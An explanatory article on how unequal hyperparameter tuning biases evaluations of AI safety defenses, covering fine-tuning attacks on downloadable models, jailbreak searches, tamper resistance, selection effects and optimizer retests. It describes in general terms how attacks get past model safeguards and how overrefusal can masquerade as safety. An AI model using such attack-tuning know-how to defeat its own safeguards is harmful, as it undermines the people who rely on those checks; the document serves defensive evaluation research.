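# Unequal tuning effort in evaluations of AI safety defenses

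## What gets tuned when a safety defense is tested

A safety defense is a training method, filter or other change meant to keep an AI model from behaving harmfully, including when someone attacks it. To judge a new defense, researchers run the same attack on a model that has it and on models that have an older defense or none, then compare how often the attack succeeds. The attack and the defenses all have settings that someone must choose, and tuning means finding good ones. If researchers tune their own defense carefully and leave everything else at default settings, their defense can look better than it is.

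Suppose a company plans to let anyone download a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A research group proposes a defense against attackers who train the downloaded model further on harmful examples. The group's paper might contain a table like this one, whose numbers are invented.

| Model | Configurations tried | Attack success rate | Accuracy on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
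| New defense | 60 | 14% | 61% |
| Rival defense A | 1 (published setting) | 52% | 58% |
| Rival defense B | 1 (published setting) | 66% | 62% |
| No defense | 1 (default setting) | 88% | 63% |

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that make the model do what the defense should prevent. The lower three rows are baselines, the methods the group compares with its own. The group ran the attack against all four models at one setting, copied from the paper that introduced the attack.

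The undefended row is included to show that the attack works at all. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which proposes a defense for downloadable models, treats a defense claim as meaningful only if the attack draws harmful content from the undefended model. The 88% meets that condition, but it is not evidence that the same attack setting suits the other three models.

### Hyperparameters, search spaces and budgets

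A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses before training or attacking, as opposed to a weight, which the model learns from data. Two of them turn up in almost every comparison. Training moves the weights in small steps, and a simple version of the step is

new θ = θ − η (g + λθ)

where θ stands for the weights and g for the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. The learning rate η fixes how far each step goes. The weight decay λ pulls every weight a little toward zero.

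Training overshoots if the learning rate is too high and barely changes the model if it is too low. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) recall the classical rule that the best learning rate varies inversely with the curvature of the error surface (strictly, with the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives). A defense that adds a penalty to the training objective or starts from different weights can change that curvature, so it may need its own learning rate. Google's guide for practitioners, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, calls such settings nuisance hyperparameters, meaning that they are not the subject of the comparison but must be optimized separately for each method to make it fair. According to the guide, learning rates under different training algorithms are different hyperparameters that share a name, and their workable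 ranges often lie orders of magnitude apart.

A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameter values, and a search space is the set of configurations that a search may try. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) compares methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Its search spaces differ greatly in size. The simplest method had 3 configurations because only its learning rate was tuned, with three possible values. Another method had three values for each of three hyperparameters, which gives 27 configurations.

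The tuning budget is the effort that goes into the search, measured in trials, compute or human time. An equal number of trials does not guarantee equal effort. In one test, *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) gives each unlearning method nine runs. For most methods, these runs combine three learning rates with three values of a second hyperparameter, but a method that has only a learning rate gets nine values of it, which is a much finer search.

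Chance also affects the results. A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training examples, and a different seed gives a somewhat different result. In safety work on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), researchers usually run each experiment once with one fixed setting because of the cost, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). Testing on a limited number of prompts adds more uncertainty. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 150 harmful prompts and 75 successful attacks, where the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Rival A's 52% in the invented table could be that uncertain, apart from any effect of tuning.

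### Three places where effort can be unequal

The group tried 60 configurations of its new defense but only one of each rival defense. The rivals' published settings were chosen for other models and data, and may work badly here. *AsFT* (2025) reports that two rival defenses keep harmful output low only within a narrow range of learning rates. The paper promotes a competing method, but if the result is right, a comparison at one learning rate outside that range would make both rivals look ineffective. Unequal tuning inflates the new defense's lead over its rivals. It doesn't affect the 14% result itself, apart from the luck involved in picking the best of 60 configurations.

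The standard training that a new defense is compared with may produce a less safe model than it has to. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, a safety-trained chat model, on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions, and varied only the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per step). The share of highly harmful answers afterwards ranged from 15.8% to 46.4%. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kwak, Alssum and colleagues, 2025) cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% by choosing standard settings well, with no special defense. A paper that compares its defense with poorly tuned standard training therefore credits the defense with an improvement that better tuning alone might produce.

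How much this matters depends on who runs the training. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers controls the learning rate and can pick a safer one. In the invented example, the attacker does the fine-tuning, so the company can tune only what happens before release. Even there, ordinary training settings may affect robustness. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) found with image classifiers that a lower learning rate in ordinary training improved robustness by up to 64% against attacks prepared on a substitute model, while a higher one improved it by up to 28% against attacks that repeatedly query the target. The same gap in tuning exists outside security. *FairPrep* (2019) points to a study of methods for making classifiers fairer that tuned those methods but not the learning algorithms underneath them.

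The published learning rate for a fine-tuning attack presumably worked on an ordinary model, but the best value against a new defense might be five times higher. An attacker who tried 40 configurations might raise the attack's success rate from 14% to 70%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) warns: "Just applying existing adversarial attacks with default hyperparameters is not sufficient". It explains that researchers have fitted those attacks and settings only to existing defenses. It calls for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense being tested, and for careful tuning of those attacks as well.

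A poorly tuned attack makes the measured attack success rate too low. If it underperforms equally against all the defenses, their ranking may still be correct, but every defense will look more effective than it is. If it is well tuned for the undefended model and poorly tuned only for the new defense, the attack's settings could account for the whole gap between 88% and 14%.

Evaluations can also tune attacks more than defenses. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests tamper resistance, the degree to which a model's safeguards survive changes to its weights or internal states. The team tuned each attack on each model with a 40-trial search, but initially trained seven defenses at the default settings from the original papers. This put the defenses at a disadvantage, and the team later retuned two of them.

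### Two goals and an opponent

Safety defenses are harder to compare fairly than methods that each get a single accuracy score on fixed test questions, partly because a defense has two goals. A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so researchers want to reduce harm while preserving usefulness. Changing one hyperparameter can improve one at the expense of the other. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ gave the best balance. Lowering it to 10⁻⁶ improved reasoning slightly but let many more attacks through, and higher rates hurt both reasoning and safety.

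With two goals, which configuration is best depends on the rule chosen for weighing them. One of the group's 60 configurations might have 9% attack success and 54% accuracy, and another 21% and 63%. *Forget What Comes Next* notes that the choice of rule can also change which method ranks first. Its remedy is to show the Pareto frontier, the configurations that no other configuration beats on both goals at once.

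Looking only at the harm score can mislead badly. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) compared unlearned models with a model retrained without the unwanted data. One method left the least unwanted knowledge at every learning rate, but at 10⁻⁴ it was also farthest from the retrained model, because such aggressive updates overshoot and damage the model being unlearned. Tests of usefulness can also be incomplete. Beyer and colleagues complain that many defense papers report capability tests but no test of overrefusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A hyperparameter search that never measures overrefusal can select settings that improve safety by making the model refuse more harmless requests.

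The attacker also has two goals, to make the model give harmful answers and to keep it capable enough to be useful. Hossain and colleagues count an attack configuration only if the model loses no more than 10% of its score on a knowledge test. When they dropped this limit and optimized only for harmful answers, one model's score fell from 59% to 18%.

The larger difficulty is that a defense has to be measured against an attacker. Average accuracy is easy to estimate by sampling questions and taking the mean, but robustness concerns the worst case. Carlini and colleagues define it through the highest error that any permitted attack can cause. Researchers usually can't compute that maximum, so they report the strongest attack they found. Apart from noise, the attack success rate they measure is therefore a lower bound on the true rate, and more effort on the attack can only raise it. Researchers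 normally have good reason to fix a poorly tuned classifier because it hurts their own result, but a poorly tuned attack makes their defense look better.

It also multiplies the work, because each configuration of the defense may have a different best attack, and a thorough search would tune the attack afresh for every one. With 60 defense configurations and 40 attack trials each, the top row of the table alone would take 2,400 attack runs. Some attacks take a lot of compute to run even once. Beyer and colleagues report that GCG, a widely used automatic search for prompts that break a model's safeguards, needs 256,000 passes through the model per prompt at its default settings.

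### Faults with similar symptoms

A weak attack design can make a defense look too good, and equal tuning would not fix this. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, list badly tuned attack hyperparameters and gradient masking as separate pitfalls. They mainly study an attack that alters an image step by step along the model's gradient. The step size is a hyperparameter, so a poor value is a tuning fault. Gradient masking means that the defended model has no usable gradient for the attack to follow. Croce and Hein examined a classifier whose gradients had rounded to zero almost everywhere. Dividing its output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made the same attack far more effective.

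Flaws in an attack's tuning and flaws in its design are not always clearly separate. On some models with masked gradients, an extreme step size worked better than the automatic scheme that Croce and Hein propose, so tuning can partly make up for a poor design. As a working rule, the tuning is at fault if a wider search over the attack's settings would expose the weakness, and the design is at fault if exposing it takes a different attack.

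A narrow threat model is a separate problem from weak tuning. A threat model states what an attacker is assumed to know, have access to and be able to spend. A defense tested only against people who type prompts may work against them and still be useless once the weights are public. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated assumptions is worthwhile research but does not break the defense. Tuning happens within those assumptions. Hossain and colleagues, for example, ran a weakened attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Those limits described an attacker with fewer resources, and choosing the learning rate within them was tuning.

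The remaining fault is tuning on the test set. Researchers should choose configurations on one set of examples and report results on another. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), which studies language models that exploit biases in their training data, chose one method's hyperparameters on the test set because it lacked a suitable alternative, and disclosed this as an important caveat. A milder case is *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026), which discloses that part of its evaluation, including two baselines, was designed after a first round of test results. Choosing a configuration by its test score inflates the reported result, because the best of several noisy results is biased upward. This selection effect shrinks when the winner is run again on fresh data or seeds. Equal tuning doesn't prevent the fault, since a group could give each method 60 trials and still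 choose every winner on the test set.

### How it happens without dishonesty

Authors have spent months on their own method and know it best. Most of what they tried in that time never enters the count of configurations, so the true figure behind the table's 60 may be far higher. Their experience also helps them tune. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (2020), 31 people with different levels of experience tuned the same network, and the more experienced got better results and used fewer resources on average. It was a small first study, and general experience is not the same as knowing one particular method, but it suggests that two methods can get the same number of trials and still be tuned with different levels of skill.

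*Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021) found evidence of unequal tuning in image classification with little data. Its retuned baseline performed far better than the baselines in earlier papers, while its reruns of those papers' proposed methods came much closer to the original results. The earlier authors had apparently tuned their own methods well and left the baselines at default settings. The comparison is inexact because data splits and training procedures differed.

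Published settings for a rival method were picked for a different model and task, so they may not suit the new test. The 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* nevertheless keeps each method's core hyperparameters from its original paper, and lists this among its principles of fair comparison. The practice is defensible because the rival's own authors chose the values, anyone can check them, and nobody can accuse the new paper of sabotage. Giving every method the same setting has the same weakness, though it looks even more impartial. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, call the blind transfer of hyperparameters between training algorithms unfair, because the best values for one may be poor for another. When Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared two unlearning methods in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*,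 one won at a shared learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and the other at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

Evaluation costs also encourage unequal tuning. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) tunes every unlearning method separately, but it uses a cheaper substitute score because one run of the full evaluation costs about $180 in fees for the language models that grade the answers. A group with less money will be tempted to save by tuning the baselines and the attack less.

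The main reason attacks get too little tuning is psychological. Carlini and colleagues observe that it is easy to assume a defense holds after working on it for a long time, especially when standard attacks fail against it. But attacks often fail because of fixable mistakes in how they were applied. Once a defense seems to hold, Carlini and colleagues ask authors to try as hard as they can to break it themselves.

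## How a larger search produces an apparent advantage

Suppose two groups publish the same defense under different names. For each trial, a group picks a configuration and a random seed, trains the model and measures the attack success rate. Across trials, the rate follows a normal distribution with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The first group runs 50 trials and reports the lowest rate. The second runs one trial at a default setting whose expected rate is also 30%. On average, the first group's defense will look about 11 points better, solely because that group ran more trials.

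### The expected best of n trials

Let F(y) be the probability that a single trial gives a rate of y or lower. The lowest of n independent trials lies above y only if all n do, which has probability (1 − F(y))ⁿ. So the lowest rate is y or less with probability

1 − (1 − F(y))ⁿ

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, use this relation to predict the progress of random search, which picks every configuration independently at random. It holds for any distribution of scores. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it leads to

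expected lowest rate = μ − σκₙ, where κₙ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, and κₙ is the expected highest of n draws from it. Inside the integral, φ(x) is the density of one draw at x, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that the other n − 1 draws fall below x. The factor n appears because any of the n draws can be the highest. By symmetry, the expected lowest draw is −κₙ. The values of κₙ below come from the web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

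| Trials | κₙ | Expected lowest attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 24.2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 22.3% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 18.8% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 16.3% |

A defense tuned with 50 trials therefore has an expected advantage of 11.2 points over one tuned with a single trial, and 3.6 points over one tuned with ten. In the first comparison, each of the 51 trials is equally likely to produce the lowest rate, so the defense with 50 trials comes out ahead with probability 50/51, or 98%. Against ten trials, the probability is 50/60, or 83%. Neither probability depends on the rates being normally distributed.

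The benefit of extra tuning trials shrinks quickly. Ten trials for the baseline would remove about two thirds of the 11.2-point bias. If both groups ran 50 trials, the expected gap would be zero, but their best results would still differ by roughly 2.5 points on average by chance. The spread within a single search is much larger, since the best and worst of 50 draws are 4.5 standard deviations apart on average, or 22.5 points here, according to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026).

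### Which part of the gap survives a fresh run

The winning trial had a good configuration, good luck, or some of both. Write the rate in one trial as

rate = μ + C + E

where C is the configuration's long-run deviation from the overall mean and E is the luck of the single run, which comes from the seed and the sample of test prompts. Lourie and colleagues model scores in the same way, and their data support it fairly well. They trained 1,024 configurations in each of three settings and then retrained a few of the image classifiers 128 times each. The seed noise was close to normal, with a constant spread among the better configurations and a larger one among the worst.

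Let h² be the share of the variance in scores that comes from C. If C and E are independent and normal, then on average a fraction h² of the winner's lead over the mean belongs to its configuration. The gap splits into

persists on a fresh run: h²σκₙ

vanishes on a fresh run: (1 − h²)σκₙ

If each source contributes half the variance, about 5.6 of the 11.2 points persist when the first group retrains the winning configuration with new seeds and tests it on new prompts. The group reports 18.8%, but the rate in these new tests averages 24.4%. Likewise, 1.8 points of the 3.6-point gap between 50 trials and ten persist.

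The 5.6 points that persist are a real improvement, and anyone who adopts the configuration will benefit. But they come from tuning rather than the method, since the second group could have gained them with 50 trials of its own. Rerunning the best configuration many times with new seeds and prompts will not reveal this, so a paper can report tight error bars and still credit its defense with a gain that tuning the baseline would have matched.

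Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same split for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best. The persistent part is given by the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will reach the offspring. When Hu and Tang chose the best of four rewrites on 16 test items, between 1% and 51% of its measured lead held up on other items, depending on the task and model. The formula predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064. It somewhat overestimated the fraction where a few disastrous rewrites gave the true effects heavy tails.

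Hu and Tang also distinguish luck that all candidates share from luck that differs between trials. Only the second kind contributes to the selection effect. If every trial uses the same prompts, an unusually easy set lowers every rate together, which does not help any one configuration win.

A half-and-half split is plausible for a small safety test. With 150 independent prompts and a true rate of 30%, sampling alone produces a standard deviation of 3.7 points, close to the 3.5 that the split assumes. Using the same prompts in every trial would reduce the part of this noise that affects comparisons between trials, while seed noise would add to it. Larger tests reduce the overstatement a great deal. In Hu and Tang's longer runs, which reused the same items for many rounds of selection, the final score overstated accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 points when the test had 16 items and by 1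 to 5 points when it had 256.

Leaderboards have the same problem because they pick the best of many models. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that the top scores on 14 language-model benchmarks are between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the estimate is 0.9 points, while the median new record in 2025 beat the old one by 0.8 points. Among models of equal ability, this bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

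Searching over seeds alone almost isolates the selection effect. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was 94.42%, and the best runs exceeded 95%. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so h² was close to zero. The result did not hold for very short training, for one unstable language model, or when the test data differed in kind from the training data.

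It may not hold for robustness either. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no small change alters the classifier's answer. Ten networks for recognizing handwritten digits had almost identical accuracy, but at one size of permitted change their certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Networks that did well on half the inputs also did well on the other half, so some seeds produced networks that really were more robust. This correlation between the halves was weak on photographs of Mars.

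Le and Cao also collected 11 papers that propose ways to raise certified robustness. None reported confidence intervals, and the largest gain was 9.85 points, less than the largest standard deviation on either dataset (28.9 and 11.8). But those deviations are for the least favorable size of change. At five of the six sizes tested on the Mars photographs, the deviation was at most 6.3 points, which five of the 11 gains exceed. The digit result also complicates the split, because when seeds really differ, a lucky seed's advantage remains if the group releases that exact model, but not if someone else trains a new one by the same method.

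In a very long search, luck accounts for more of the apparent improvement. In Lourie and colleagues' model, configurations have a best attainable average score, so C stops improving once the search gets near it. The noise has no such limit, so the reported rate keeps falling after the search stops finding better configurations.

### An attack tuned on the undefended model

The same arithmetic applies to attacks, except that the best result is now the highest success rate. Suppose an undefended model and a defended one are equally vulnerable, with attack success rates on each that average 30% across configurations and have a standard deviation of 5 points. The defense changes only which configurations work, for example by changing the attack's best learning rate. The researchers try 50 attack configurations on the undefended model, then run the strongest one unchanged on the defended model.

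The undefended model's reported rate averages 41.2%. The defended model's rate depends on how well attack settings carry over, meaning the correlation between a configuration's long-run effects on the two models. The results below again assume that half the variance is due to luck.

| Carry-over | Undefended, as reported | Undefended, fresh run | Defended | Reported gap | Gap on a fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
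| Complete (1) | 41.2% | 35.6% | 35.6% | 5.6 | 0 |
| Half (0.5) | 41.2% | 35.6% | 32.8% | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| None (0) | 41.2% | 35.6% | 30.0% | 11.2 | 5.6 |

In every row, tuning the attack for 50 trials on the defended model itself would also have reached a 41.2% success rate, or 35.6% on a fresh run, so the defense does not protect against an attacker who tunes against it.

With complete carry-over, the whole gap is a selection effect, and running the chosen attack again on the undefended model removes it. With no carry-over, 5.6 points of the gap remain no matter how often the researchers repeat both measurements, and only retuning the attack on the defended model would remove them. Carry-over can also be negative if researchers develop a defense while watching one attack configuration, because the defense may then be weak mainly against other configurations.

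The two inequalities can add up. If the researchers also try 50 configurations of the defense against the fixed attack, with no carry-over and the same spread of results, they would report 18.8% for the defended model and 41.2% for the undefended one. The gap would be 22.5 points (calculated before rounding), even though the defense's average configuration leaves the model as vulnerable as before.

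### Performance as a function of budget

If the best result depends on the number of trials, a single best result is an incomplete report. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting expected validation performance: the score that the best of n trials would reach on average, for every n up to the number of trials actually run. Validation data are the examples that researchers set aside for choosing configurations. The formula is

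E[best of n] = Σ v · (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

The sum runs over the observed scores v, and P is the fraction of trials that scored at most v in the first bracketed term and less than v in the second. The difference in brackets estimates the probability that the best of n trials scores exactly v. Researchers need no extra training runs, because the trials from one random search supply all the scores.

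Suppose four trials of a defense block 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of attacks. For the best of two trials (n = 2), the formula gives the four scores weights of 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the expected best is 81.25%. This is slightly too low because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Tang, Lee and colleagues proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) that the estimate is biased downward for every n above 1 unless the scores never vary. They recommend averaging over all sets of n different trials, which gives 83.3% here. In one of their simulations, with 25 trials per method, the bias was large enough to rank the worse of two document classifiers first.

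Which of two defenses looks better can depend on the number of trials, even when both get the same number. Suppose defense A's attack success rate has a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 3 points, while defense B's has a mean of 35% and a standard deviation of 7 points. After n trials each, the expected lowest rates are 30 − 3κₙ for A and 35 − 7κₙ for B, which are equal when κₙ = 1.25, between the fifth and sixth trials. A is ahead by 5 points with one trial each, but B is ahead by 4 points with 50 each, at 19.3% against 23.3%.

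Dodge and colleagues found such crossings in practice. When sorting movie reviews into five grades, logistic regression, a simple classifier, had higher expected accuracy than a neural network for budgets below about 10 trials, but the neural network did better with more. In another test, the best of three ways to represent words changed as the budget grew from under two hours of computing to ten days. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands for such curves, so researchers can tell whether a crossing is more than noise. Sivaprasad and colleagues used the same idea to build a benchmarking procedure for training algorithms.

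The curve shows how much tuning went into a result, but it cannot separate better configurations from selection effects because it plots the expected best observed score, which includes luck. If defense B's wider spread came entirely from seeds, its curve would still cross A's, but its winning configuration would return to about 35% on a fresh run. Separating the two effects requires fresh runs of the winning configurations.

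Dodge and colleagues also worked backward from results in earlier papers to estimate how many tuning trials had produced them. One paper introduced a new model for judging whether one sentence follows from another and compared it with three baselines. The reported accuracy of the simplest baseline matched what about 2 random trials would achieve, while the new model's accuracy matched what about 20 would achieve. More tuning raised all four models well above the published figures and changed which one led. The estimates depend on search spaces that Dodge and colleagues had to choose themselves, because the original paper did not describe its search.

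Giving each method the same number of trials would not have made the comparison fair, because good hyperparameters are harder to find for some methods than for others. In the noise-free version of Lourie and colleagues' model, the chance that a random configuration scores in the best tenth of the range of scores is 0.1 raised to the power γ/2, where γ is roughly the number of hyperparameters that matter. For γ = 2 the chance is 10%, so 7 trials give better than even odds of at least one success. It falls to 0.1% for γ = 6, and 693 trials are needed for better than even odds. Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple rule makes a comparison fair, partly because nobody can measure how much past experience has already narrowed the search range for a familiar method.

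An unequal comparison is safe to interpret when the method with the smaller tuning budget wins, because more tuning for the winner would not change the result. So a lightly tuned new defense that beats carefully tuned rivals has good evidence behind it, provided the attack was strong against all of them.

### Searches that support opposite conclusions

So far the number of trials has varied while the search space stayed fixed, but the choice of space can decide the result by itself. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) show this in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* by repeating a well-known comparison of SGD and Adam, two algorithms for adjusting a network's weights, on an image classifier. With only the learning rate tuned, SGD reached higher accuracy. When they also tuned ε, a constant in Adam's update rule that most people leave at its default, the two were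 essentially equal. The first result looked statistically solid, but a significance test only accounts for variation between seeds within a search, not for the possibility that a different search would have reversed the conclusion. The unlearning methods whose ranking reverses when their shared learning rate changes are a similar case.

Cooper and colleagues call this problem hyperparameter deception, though the researchers doing the tuning may be honest. To analyze it, they define epistemic hyperparameter optimization as the process of running a set of search procedures and applying a rule that turns their records into conclusions such as "SGD beats Adam". The process is deceptive if different search settings or different luck could have led to the opposite conclusion.

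How much "could have" covers is the difficult part. Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon who wants to mislead the reader. The demon may run searches with any permitted search settings and any seeds, and may delete records before showing the rest, but has only a limited expected computing time t. The demon stands for the worst case of choices that researchers usually make by habit or convenience. Cooper and colleagues use modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, because they see no sensible way to assign probabilities to people's choices of search space. Their condition is

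not (◇ₜ B p and ◇ₜ B not-p)

where B means "the reader concludes" and ◇ₜ means "the demon can reliably bring it about within time t". A process that meets the condition cannot let the same demon prove both p and its opposite.

Their defended random search works toward this by requiring agreement. Researchers run K × R random trials and divide them into R groups of K. They draw a conclusion from each group separately, as if it were the only search, and accept it only if all R groups agree. Otherwise they conclude nothing. Cooper and colleagues prove that no demon with time t can defeat this procedure if

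R ≥ √(t · e^(γK) / K)

In this formula, γ limits how much the permitted search distributions can differ, so that no configuration is more than e^γ times as likely under one as under another. (This γ is unrelated to the one in Lourie and colleagues' model.) Because R grows with the square root of t, honest researchers can in principle protect themselves against a demon with far more computing time.

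The limit on search distributions is very restrictive in practice. Suppose time is measured in trials, the demon has 10,000 of them, and K = 10. If probabilities may differ by about 10%, R must be at least 53, or 530 trials in all. If they may differ by a factor of two, R must be at least 1,012, and the honest researchers need 10,120 trials, more than the demon has. Probabilities under a search that fixes ε and one that varies it differ by an unbounded factor, so the theorem does not cover the change that reversed the SGD result. The guarantee applies only if researchers have already agreed on nearly the same search space. Cooper and colleagues suggest widening the range of each hyperparameter until performance starts to fall, and they did this for ε first.

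They then tested a looser version on 200 runs per algorithm. It drew 10,000 small random samples of the runs, took a majority verdict in each, and accepted a conclusion if enough of the verdicts agreed. In about 79% of the samples, the verdict was that SGD was not better than Adam. The procedure therefore accepted that conclusion with a threshold of 75% but reached no conclusion with a threshold of 80%. The theorem requires unanimity, so its guarantee does not extend to this version.

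Even the strict version guarantees only that the permitted searches cannot lead to contradictory conclusions within the time limit, not that they identify the better algorithm. A procedure that never reached a conclusion would also meet this guarantee. If every permitted search left ε at its default, all the groups could wrongly agree that SGD wins. Likewise, if every permitted attack search covers only learning rates that suit an undefended model, all the groups may agree that a defense works when a wider search would break it.

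## Optimizer and architecture comparisons repeated with careful tuning

The calculations above show how unequal tuning can create an apparent advantage. Measuring the size of that advantage in real papers requires repeating published comparisons with every method properly tuned. Researchers outside AI safety have done this for network architectures and for optimizers, the algorithms, such as SGD and Adam, that use gradients to update a network's weights.

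### Retests from 2017 to 2021

By 2017, papers had reported record results for a series of new language model designs. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared two of them with the LSTM, a 1997 design that often served as the baseline. The two new designs were the Recurrent Highway Network and one found by an automated search over thousands of candidates. Melis and colleagues gave all three designs the same number of weights and ran an automatic tuner separately on each to choose the learning rate, weight decay and several other hyperparameters. The tuner ran about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs.

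The table gives perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, for models with 24 to 28 million weights. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Design | Best earlier result | After separate tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design from automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

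When Melis and colleagues retuned the models, the LSTM moved from last place to first. The Recurrent Highway Network improved least, probably because its inventors had already tuned it more than anyone had tuned the LSTM. Melis and colleagues call such uneven tuning nearly unavoidable while a new model is under development. They could not rule out that their own setup favored LSTMs.

On a second dataset, WikiText-2, the LSTM again had the lowest perplexity, 65.9 against 69.8 and 75.6 for its rivals. Earlier papers had reused their Penn Treebank settings on WikiText-2. When Melis and colleagues did the same with a one-layer LSTM, its perplexity was 76.3, worse than either tuned rival. On a third dataset the designs performed nearly equally, though training was much shorter than in the original work.

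After so many trials, the best models might just have been lucky, so Melis and colleagues retrained them with new seeds. The original runs had beaten the average rerun by about one standard deviation, whereas the best of even 200 trials that differed only by luck would have been 2.75 standard deviations ahead. Melis and colleagues regard a perplexity gap of 1.0 as statistically robust, and the LSTM led the automated design on Penn Treebank by 1.4, which is not far above that.

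Two years later, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, pointed out that some optimizers contain others as special cases. The momentum method adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, and becomes plain SGD when that fraction is zero. Adam contains momentum in a less obvious way. Its step is roughly

α · m / (√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradients and v is a running average of their squares. The constant ε, which Cooper and colleagues later tuned in their reversal, prevents division by zero and has a default of 10⁻⁸. But if ε is far larger than √v, the denominator hardly varies and the step becomes (α/ε) · m, which is momentum with a learning rate of α/ε. Adam can therefore imitate momentum as closely as anyone wants, and fully tuned Adam should never lose to fully tuned momentum.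 A paper that reports such a loss has not tuned Adam enough.

Wilson and colleagues reported in 2017 that Adam did worse than SGD. Choi and colleagues found the same on an image classifier when they followed the 2017 protocol and tuned only the learning rate. When they also tuned the momentum setting and ε, all four optimizers reached almost the same error. They also repeated a test from a 2019 benchmark by Schneider and colleagues, using a language model trained on *War and Peace*. When they tuned only the learning rate, as the benchmark had, SGD came out slightly ahead. When they tuned everything, Adam came first, momentum second and SGD last. Across four other tasks, the best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude.

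Choi and colleagues gave each optimizer its own search space and 10, 50 or 100 trials, depending on the task. In many cases, fewer than 20 trials would have been enough. These counts exclude the preliminary runs used to set the search spaces. Optimizers still differed after full tuning. On a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, Adam reached the target error in 60% as many steps as momentum.

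In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) compared 15 optimizers on eight problems and varied the tuning budget. The four budgets were a single run at the default setting and random searches of 25, 50 and 75 trials. They combined each budget with four schedules for changing the learning rate during training, which gave 1,920 combinations and, with repeats, 53,760 training runs. They tuned with one seed and then reran each best configuration with ten seeds.

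No optimizer performed best overall, and rankings changed with the tuning budget and the learning rate schedule. With a constant learning rate, 50 tuning trials improved on the default setting by a median of about 3.4%. Trying several optimizers at their defaults and keeping the best worked about as well as tuning one of them. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the spread between optimizers looked similar to the spread from retuning or reseeding a single one.

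They tuned less extensively than Choi and colleagues. They did not tune Adam's ε, and they used similar search ranges for similar hyperparameters when an optimizer's inventors gave no guidance. Some optimizers may have done badly because the range did not suit them. The benchmark also had no transformers, so it could not show which optimizer is best for large language models.

### AdamW and ten rivals

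AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, has been the default optimizer for language models for years. Many papers have proposed alternatives and claimed that these train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In a 2025 study, revised in October 2026, Wen and colleagues tested AdamW and ten of these alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They varied the amount of training text from one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter.

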